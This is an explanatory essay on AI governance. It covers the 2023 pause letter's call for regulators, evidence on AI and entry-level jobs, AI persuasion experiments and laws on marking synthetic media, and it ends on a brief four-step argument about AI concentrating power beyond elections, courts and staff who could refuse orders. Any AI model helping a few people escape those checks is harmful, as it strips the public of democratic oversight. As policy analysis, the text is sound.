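# Should AI developers work with governments to build regulators for human-competitive AI?

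## What is being proposed, and where does the proposal come from?

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how people develop and use artificial intelligence, through laws, institutions and company policies. One open question is whether the companies that build advanced AI should help governments set up the bodies that will regulate them. The best-known demand that they do so is in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute wrote that AI developers "must work with policymakers to dramatically accelerate development of robust AI governance systems", and listed seven things that such systems should include at a minimum. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. Institute staff wrote it in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio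 and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

Most of the publicity went to another request in the same letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The pause did not happen. A year later Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He could also point to some action by governments, including an American executive order on safety testing and the European Union's AI Act. The institute had never expected governments to adopt its seven governance measures within six months, so the demand for regulators does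 not depend on the pause.

Two early critics of the letter raised worries that apply to regulators as much as to a pause. Kahn (2023) reported both in the Fortune article *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and company founder, called it awful innovation policy for governments to pause technologies they do not understand. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to regulate.

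### The seven demands

The letter describes each item in only a phrase. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute explained most of them in a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which the explanations below draw on.

1. New regulatory authorities dedicated to AI. The institute endorsed a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek, under which a national agency would decide which systems fall under its oversight, require companies to assess the effects of those systems, act on the dangers that the assessments reveal, and publish the general lessons.
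2. Tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power. Training a leading model in 2023 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a government can count chips more easily than it can count talent or ideas. The institute wanted access to computing power on that scale to depend on a completed risk assessment.
3. Provenance and watermarking, meaning marks that show where a piece of content or a model came from. They would help people tell real pictures and text from synthetic ones, and help a developer trace a stolen model. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto the internet in early March 2023, and by mid-April Meta still did not know who had leaked it.
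4. Auditing and certification. Accredited outsiders would examine a powerful system and certify it before release. The United States had only a voluntary framework at the time, and the institute complained that a company following it could identify a risk to society and simply accept it.
5. Liability for harm that AI causes. For general-purpose systems the institute asked for strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless.
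6. Public money for technical safety research. The brief contrasts almost $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with about 100 people working full time on making AI safe, a count that the institute itself thought was probably too low.
7. Well-resourced institutions for coping with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause, "especially to democracy".

The last item is a different kind of request from the first. A regulatory authority oversees developers to keep dangerous or badly made systems away from the public. An institution for coping with disruption would work with the rest of society, and might support people who lose their jobs or protect an election from a flood of fabricated material. Even if a regulator ensured that a translation system was secure, accurate and thoroughly tested, translators would still lose work to it. The two kinds of institution also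 need different information from developers. A regulator mainly wants to know how a system behaves, while a labour ministry would care more about who is buying it and what work they use it for.

The institute has done much less to develop this second request. None of the seven recommendations in its April brief concerns an institution for coping with disruption. Aguirre repeated the request in 2024 but again did not propose a design.

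### What "human-competitive" meant

The letter applies to AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". Its drafters thought that systems were then "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and cited two papers on GPT-4, one of them OpenAI's technical report. General tasks meant the ordinary range of intellectual work. Kahn gave coding, drafting legal documents and analysing data as examples of what people had begun to worry about. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute distinguished human-competitive AI from "artificial general intelligence", which it described as AI that competes with the best humans at almost any task and treated as still to come. A human-competitive system therefore had to do many things about as well as people do, but did not have to outperform the best of them.

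Not everyone who signed the letter had the same test in mind. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, cared most about machines' new ability to pass for human in conversation. He denied that the letter attributed autonomy to GPT-4, and thought the likelier danger was people using it maliciously or carelessly. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the framing altogether and thought the letter fed AI hype.

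The AI systems described as "human-competitive" in 2023 have since changed a great deal. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do on its own, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates how long a task a given model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that length at 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all before a correction METR made in March 2026. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, the estimate is at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR can say little more than that, because it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and the people METR times know little about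 the project, as a new hire would, so the figures do not mean that a model can do any two-day job.

"Human-competitive" is too vague to set the limits of a regulator's authority, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. The institute suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for a model's power. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The paper acknowledges that this definition is not yet precise enough for a law. Companies that train the most capable models are now usually called frontier developers, and each law sets its own threshold, in computing power or revenue. There are few of these companies by any definition, so a government can practically deal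 with each one directly, but most of what it hears would come from a handful of firms.

### Three kinds of cooperation

To "work with policymakers" could mean at least three things.

A developer can give a regulator information and leave the regulator to decide what it means. An AI company does this when it reports that a large training run is under way or that a model has behaved dangerously, much as a restaurant owner does when she shows a health inspector her kitchen records.

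AI developers can help write the rules, much as electricians sit on the committees that draw up wiring codes. This was already happening in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but it does not commit those companies to its proposals. The Future of Life Institute referred readers to a detailed scheme for monitoring computing power that Anthropic employees had helped draft.

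A developer can also help carry out oversight, by running the safety tests a regulator relies on or, to a lesser degree, by lending engineers to a government's own testers. The first arrangement resembles Britain's yearly roadworthiness test, which private garages perform on the state's behalf. Many of those garages also sell the repairs that a failed test makes necessary.

These forms of help differ in how much they leave to the public body. A government can demand information by law and remain the only judge of it, although a company may still shade what it reports. A company that helps draft a rule can influence what counts as a breach, and if it also does the testing, it can influence whether anyone finds one. An argument for disclosure therefore does not by itself justify letting developers draft rules or carry out inspections. The letter makes a similar division. Its signatories wanted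 laboratories and independent experts to write safety protocols together during the pause, but left auditing and oversight to independent outsiders alone.

### What a regulator can do

A regulator here means a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules. Its powers over AI developers could range from mild to severe.

Required disclosure means a company must publish specified facts, such as the results of its safety tests, or give them to the regulator. Registration means it must enter itself, a model or a large computing cluster on an official list, so that the regulator knows whom to watch. Neither prevents a company from doing anything, but under licensing it may not release a model, or in a stricter scheme even train one, until the regulator agrees. In an audit, an outsider examines the company or its model. A government can require audits separately or as a condition of a licence.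 An order to stop lets the regulator halt a training run or take a model off the market once danger appears. Fines punish a company after it has broken the rules.

The choice among these powers determines whether a developer must prove its system is safe or a regulator must find fault with it. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for licences that a developer would get only by proving its system "safe, secure, and ethical" (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023). Under such a scheme, doubt about the system would count against the developer. A regulator that can only issue fines and stop orders normally has to find the fault itself, which requires more knowledge of the company's inner workings. A licensing body also needs expertise, to tell a good proof from a bad one. Anderljung and colleagues thought that voluntary certification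 would probably not be enough. They left open whether governments should give a supervisory authority the power to identify and punish breaches, or should license the deployment and perhaps the development of frontier models. They warned that either approach could stifle innovation or move too slowly.

Testing institutes and standards bodies are easy to confuse with regulators, but neither can order a developer to stop. A testing institute examines models and reports what it finds. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models but cannot order a company to change or withdraw them. A standards body writes technical specifications, such as how to conduct a sound risk assessment, which companies may ignore unless a law makes them binding. One such body is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote the voluntary framework that the Future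 of Life Institute found too weak. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, published by Brookings, proposes separating these jobs: a neutral technical agency sets the standards, approved independent auditors check models against them, and a designated government body grants or refuses the licence. Only the licensing body is a regulator.

### Two readings of "must"

The signatories did not explain why developers *must* take part, and one could give two quite different reasons.

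One reading is that companies that expose the public to a serious risk have a moral duty to help control it, whether or not this suits them. Much of the letter's language fits this reading, especially its statement that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Bengio gave similar reasons for signing. He wanted more protection for the public, and he saw the concentration of power in a few individuals, companies or countries as a danger to democracy. If companies have this duty, one that refuses to help does wrong even if the government writes good rules without it.

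The other reason is practical. Rules written without the developers will be worse, because developers know things about their systems that nobody else does. Catelijne Muller, a member of the EU's expert group on AI, complained in a statement at the front of the Future of Life Institute's April brief that outsiders did not know how companies built these systems or what they trained them on. Companies may also have their own practical reason to cooperate. Bengio suspected that many people inside them hoped for regulation, because the release of ChatGPT had given the less cautious firms an advantage that common rules would remove.

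The two readings support different kinds of cooperation. A moral duty to the public is most plausibly a duty to disclose and to obey, which does not by itself entitle a company to help officials draft the rules. The prudential argument could justify that role, but only if developers' knowledge improves the rules more than their interests distort them, and only if public bodies cannot get the same knowledge elsewhere. If either condition fails, the moral duty remains. By 2024 Aguirre had little faith left in voluntary cooperation and wrote that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". Legislators can impose some of it by compelling a company to hand over its test results, but they would find it much harder to compel its engineers to give honest advice on a draft rule.

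## What economic disruption would public bodies have to deal with, and what could developers contribute?

The 2023 letter called for institutions that could cope with economic disruption but did not describe the disruption. Economists now have more than three years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they have found no mass unemployment. They disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to get a first office job.

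### The evidence on jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which handles payroll for over 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how susceptible a job's tasks are to automation by a language model.

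Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers did not leave or lose those jobs more often than before, and base pay hardly changed.

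Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Jobs exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline only reversed that boom, although they fell well below their pre-pandemic level. Exposed jobs also tend to need a degree, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate jobs. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

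It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country. The sample leans towards larger firms and more exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. Government administrative records give a result closer to ADP's. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, used matched records of employers and employees to estimate that early-career employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

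The main rival explanation is remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance, so a firm that went remote during the pandemic has a reason to prefer experienced staff whether or not it uses AI. Remote work and AI also affected much the same jobs, with software developers near the top for both and janitors near the bottom. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the two effects using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI exposure alone, a large increase in exposure (two standard deviations) was associated with juniors' share of new hires falling by about 5 percentage points by 2025. Remote work alone gave a similar figure. When they put both into one model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply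 and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. On the blog Liberty Street Economics, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agree that remote work has contributed, and note that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely.

AI may still have played a part. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring. When two causes overlap so closely, estimates of how much each contributed can also depend on how researchers measure them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test as closely as they could on ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online professional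 profiles and job advertisements.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether AI was keeping large numbers of graduates out of work. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to examine people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They focused on June, July and August 2026, because new graduates enter the job market in those months and a large effect should have been visible. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, whom official statistics leave out, added nearly 2 points to the rate but did not change the result.

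This finding conflicts with the Stanford one less than it seems. If a graduate who hoped to be a programmer works in a shop instead, she counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but ADP's figures include one fewer young programmer. The survey also covers few people in any one age group, so it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment.

Any effect might still be small partly because most US businesses do not yet use AI. Between 17% and 20% used it from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large employers use AI more, so the share of firms using it rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. Individuals report even more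 use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025.

The growth in firms' use of AI since 2023 is hard to measure. Fortune (2024) reported a Census figure of 3.7% of firms for autumn 2023, when the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it widened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the older and newer figures are not comparable. These surveys also count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has automated its call centre.

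Firms that use AI heavily do not necessarily hire fewer beginners. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. The firms that invested most in AI increased their entry-level headcount by 12% over the two years after adopting it. This may only be because growing companies both buy more software and hire more people.

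*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 and found that they expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, most of all at entry level. In an experiment, each manager imagined needing extra capacity, either for standardised tasks or for tasks that required judgement. Those who imagined tasks that required judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. These are intentions, and firms may not act on them.

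The fall in entry-level hiring is probably real, because it appears in payroll data, online CVs and government records. Researchers have not settled how much of it AI caused, and the answer affects what governments should do. Lambert and Schindler think firms can learn to train beginners who work remotely, but that a fall caused mainly by AI would call for more drastic policies.

### What public bodies could do

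Most economic policies need authority over millions of employers, access to pay records, or public money that only a legislature can grant. A regulator set up to oversee a few AI developers has none of these.

Governments need better data on how AI affects jobs, whatever they decide to do next. Some of the most detailed and timely figures on young workers in jobs exposed to AI come from a private payroll company and a university laboratory, which plans monthly updates, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Official surveys either lack the necessary detail or are too small to give precise answers. A national statistical office such as the Census Bureau is the natural body to produce better figures, because it can already use employers' records and must by law keep them confidential.

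California will use layoff notices to track job losses from automation. Employers there must already give the state 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people. From 1 January 2027, the state's SB 951 will require a firm whose layoffs result wholly or substantially from automation to say so in the notice and list the jobs and functions involved, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The state's employment department will publish summaries of the notices and, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*, quarterly reports on displacement. But a firm that stops hiring does not lay anyone off, so most of what the Stanford economists found will not appear in these notices.

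Retraining is a job for labour departments, colleges and employers, because they already know the workers and run the courses. Deciding what to teach is harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks or written procedures, while experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. They call this pattern only suggestive. If it holds, governments would do better to subsidise apprenticeships and first jobs than to pay for more classroom courses. Rost and Stephany worry that if AI does the simple work on which beginners used to learn, firms will in the long term need another way to produce the experienced staff they still want.

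Wage insurance covers part of the difference in pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. The United States has run a small scheme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half of the lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A labour department could run a larger scheme through the offices that pay unemployment benefit, because they already hold earnings records.

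The following calculation is illustrative. It estimates the yearly cost if AI displaced 1% of US workers, and every input is a round-number assumption:

- 160 million people work in the United States, so 1.6 million lose their jobs, all at the start of the year.
- Three-quarters of them, or 1.2 million, find new work immediately and claim for the whole year.
- They earned $60,000 on average before and earn 20% less now, a loss of $12,000 each.
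- The scheme pays half of that loss, or $6,000 each, with no age limit and no cap.
- Administration costs nothing, and the scheme does not change how people look for work.

Paying 1.2 million people $6,000 each would cost $7.2 billion a year, or $45 for each person in work. If the scheme paid for two years and AI displaced another 1% every year, two groups would be claiming at once from the second year, doubling the cost to $14.4 billion. The cost would also double if the new jobs paid 40% less instead of 20%.

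The 400,000 people who did not find work would get nothing from this scheme and would need unemployment benefit. Wage insurance would also not help graduates who never got a first job, because they have no earlier wage to insure. It works best for experienced workers who move to other jobs, but the Stanford economists found no comparable employment gap among experienced workers.

Taxes and public funds could reach people whom wage insurance misses, because nobody would have to prove that AI had cost a particular person a job. A government could tax AI companies' profits or their computing power, or it could hold shares in them through a public fund and pay citizens a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil wealth. However, the dividend would depend on AI companies making large profits that the government could tax or share in, and a tax on computing power would fall on useful work as well as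 on harmful displacement. Legislatures would have to set such taxes, treasuries would collect them, and an investment board could manage the fund. Keeping a safety regulator out of this work would avoid a conflict of interest. If a regulator's fund grew with the profits of AI companies, the officials deciding whether to halt a dangerous model would have a financial reason to let it run.

Governments can also limit how employers use AI. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files,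 and must tell the employee in writing. The statute does not define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to define it. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion.

Lawmakers put SB 947's rules in the state's Labor Code, and a labour inspectorate could enforce rules like these. A safety regulator might test a scoring system thoroughly and still not know whether a warehouse manager checked its output before firing someone. The rules protect workers from careless dismissal but do not stop a company from employing fewer of them.

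### What developers could contribute

Data is the most useful thing developers could give these bodies. An AI company can see what kinds of work people use its models for, in more detail than any government survey collects. Anthropic publishes some of this data in the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches requests to its model Claude with the tasks of different occupations. The index also distinguishes requests that hand a task over to Claude from requests for help with a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to look for a mechanism behind the employment gap. They found that young people's employment had fallen most in occupations where people tended to hand tasks over, with no similar decline where people mostly used Claude for help. They consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be reducing entry-level employment. OpenAI researchers also helped develop the main exposure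 ratings used in the study.

Public bodies would need more than the index, because it covers one company's users, Claude itself classifies the requests, and Anthropic decides what to release. The first release covered only the consumer application, while later ones also included use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude. A statistical office could solve much of the problem if the law let it require every large developer to report the same categories in confidence. It would still have to compare the reports with payroll records to find out whether anyone had lost work.

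Developers also know before anyone else what their next models can do. If a labour ministry learned several months ahead that a model could reliably do routine bookkeeping, it could prepare advice and funding for bookkeepers. But developers have no special knowledge of how employers will respond. Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that US unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Officials should ask developers what the models can do, and rely on labour economists for forecasts about jobs.

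Both companies have also proposed economic policies. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of ideas for governments to consider, without endorsing them all. They included grants for training workers, taxes on computing power, national funds that would own stakes in AI, and faster permits for AI infrastructure, which Anthropic itself needs. Altman proposed in a 2021 essay that the United States tax large companies and private land, and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen. In 2025 OpenAI announced a plan to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, which would also teach many of them to use products like its own.

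Commercial interests could lead developers to overstate or understate AI's economic effects when they advise governments. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told reporters that developers have strong incentives to present AI as transformative, because this encourages investment in the computing infrastructure they need. A company that fears a tax on automation, however, has an incentive to play down job losses. Officials can check for bias in usage data by auditing the figures and comparing them across companies. They would find it much harder to check a developer's opinion on which tax would do the least damage, especially if the developer would have to pay it. There is therefore a good case for requiring developers to report usage data, but a much weaker one for letting them help write the taxes.

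## What political disruption would public bodies have to deal with, and what could developers contribute?

The signatories of the 2023 letter were especially concerned about democracy. AI could plausibly disrupt it in at least three ways: by changing voters' minds in conversation, by filling campaigns with realistic fakes, or by giving a few people so much power that elections and courts no longer restrain them. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments, but the argument about concentrated power rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

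### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against skilled human persuaders. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford, released the paper as a preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

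The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Every group of people moved it less:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
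| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

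AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to short messages at human speed, the models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. The accuracy of a persuasive chatbot therefore depends heavily on whoever trains and deploys it.

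In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. None of the experiments measured votes, and the conditions favoured persuasion, because paid volunteers gave a stranger's argument far more attention than most voters would give a campaign. All the conversations were in text, so a human canvasser might do better in person.

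Chatbots have also changed people's stated preferences between real candidates. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

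Campaigns have more trouble than researchers getting people to talk to chatbots. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor hired the company Convos to text more than 1 million voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 people. Another firm reported a similar ratio in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from that whether the chatbot helped. If one conversation in 20 had changed a vote (a rate chosen only for illustration), the chatbot would have changed about 500 votes. That could decide a very close election but not most others.

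General-purpose chatbots may matter more, because voters start the conversations themselves. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys finding that 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. Election authorities could make the chatbots' answers more reliable by publishing accurate local voting information in a form developers can use.

US authorities already have some relevant powers. The Federal Election Commission makes federal campaigns report their spending, and the Federal Communications Commission regulates automated texts. Neither could easily ban a chatbot for being too convincing, because the First Amendment protects political persuasion, including much false political speech. A rule requiring campaigns to say when a machine is writing would stand a better chance in court. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell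 people when they are interacting with an AI system, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator, the IDPC. Disclosure may not make people harder to persuade, however, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI label did not make messages less persuasive.

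Developers can see misuse that election officials cannot. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI detected and stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some of the outlets published them. An editor who received one convincing article would have had little reason to suspect there were others.

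Outside researchers also need access to models and to some record of how people use them politically. UK AISI does not share most transcripts from the persuasion experiments, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Developers' records carry the same risks, so developers would probably have to give sensitive data to vetted researchers or a public body instead of publishing it.

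### Synthetic media

Political campaigns barely used synthetic media (pictures, recordings and videos that AI has made or altered) in 2024. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than $137 million in spending on AI-generated advertisements, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project estimated that spending for the whole midterm campaign was at least $187 million, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

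Over 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists told reporters that the advertisements had not been pivotal, partly because many were absurd, such as one that showed a Michigan Senate candidate and his allies inside a Trojan horse. This is only their opinion, and nobody can infer the advertisements' effect from the election results, because advertising can help a party that loses for other reasons.

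The best-known case of a deceptive fake has the same problem. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. He then lost the election. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, treats the recording as having influenced the election, but the candidate's defeat alone does not establish that.

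Fakes are becoming hard to detect by inspecting the file, even for a machine. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. Lawmakers have therefore focused on marking content when an AI system makes it.

The two main ways to do this are provenance records and watermarks. A provenance record describes a file's origin and later changes. The AI system writes it into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content, and other software can read it and show it to a viewer. A digital signature can reveal whether anyone has tampered with the record. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as a visible logo, or a change to the pixels or sound that people do not notice but software made for that watermark can detect.

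Both methods can fail:

- **Removal.** A screenshot makes a new file without the old metadata. Screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing programs can also remove a watermark.
- **Forgery.** Someone can put a genuine photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for an added watermark. A politician could then dismiss a real picture as a fake.
- **Gaps.** Someone running a modified model on their own computer can turn the marking off. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real.
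- **Text.** The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found the right way to watermark text much less clear than for images and video. A mark on pictures would not have exposed the Iranian articles.

California's SB 942, passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it applies to generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and supply a free tool for detecting content generated by their own systems. Text is exempt. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect and display provenance data, and from 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users mark genuine recordings. The attorney general and other public lawyers can seek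 $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

California rewrote the law within two months. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 and effective immediately, removed the 1 million user threshold and the visible-label option, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law still requires a hidden disclosure. To the extent technically feasible, it must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and be extremely difficult to remove.

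The European Union's AI Act covers text as well. Since 2 August 2026 it has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, according to IDPC. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected, though providers of systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to comply. Independent experts wrote it with input from industry, academics and civil society, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

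Developers have to do the marking, because an election official who finds a picture online cannot add a trustworthy record of how it was made. Developers also know which marks survive ordinary editing. The author of SB 1000 argued that the original law did not accurately describe the leading provenance technology, and technical advice can correct such errors. Whether to require visible labels is only partly a technical question. TechNet, a technology industry association, called them unfeasible. The bill's author worried that viewers would assume anything without a label was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for ordinary people to learn where a picture came from. Engineers can advise on feasibility, but they have no special authority on which of these risks matters more.

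US courts generally accept requirements to state plain facts more readily than bans on political speech. California passed three laws on election deepfakes in 2024. One prohibited distributing certain deceptive election material, and another made large platforms remove or label it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legal challenges have blocked both, but reports no such block on the third, which requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material. A label can also burden a speaker, however. Disability Rights California pointed out that some people use AI voices because they cannot speak, so a label could misrepresent their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly for this purpose until 2029.

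### Concentration of power

Some people worry that highly capable AI could put a few companies, or a government that commands them, beyond ordinary checks. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do much of the work for which powerful people now need many others, such as persuading voters, gathering intelligence and running offices.
2. Only a few companies can build the best systems, and a government can pressure those companies or take control of them.
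3. Whoever commands the systems no longer depends on staff, officials or soldiers who might refuse an order, resign or tell the press.
4. Elections, courts and legislatures rely on such people to obey the law and expose abuses, so they stop working as checks.

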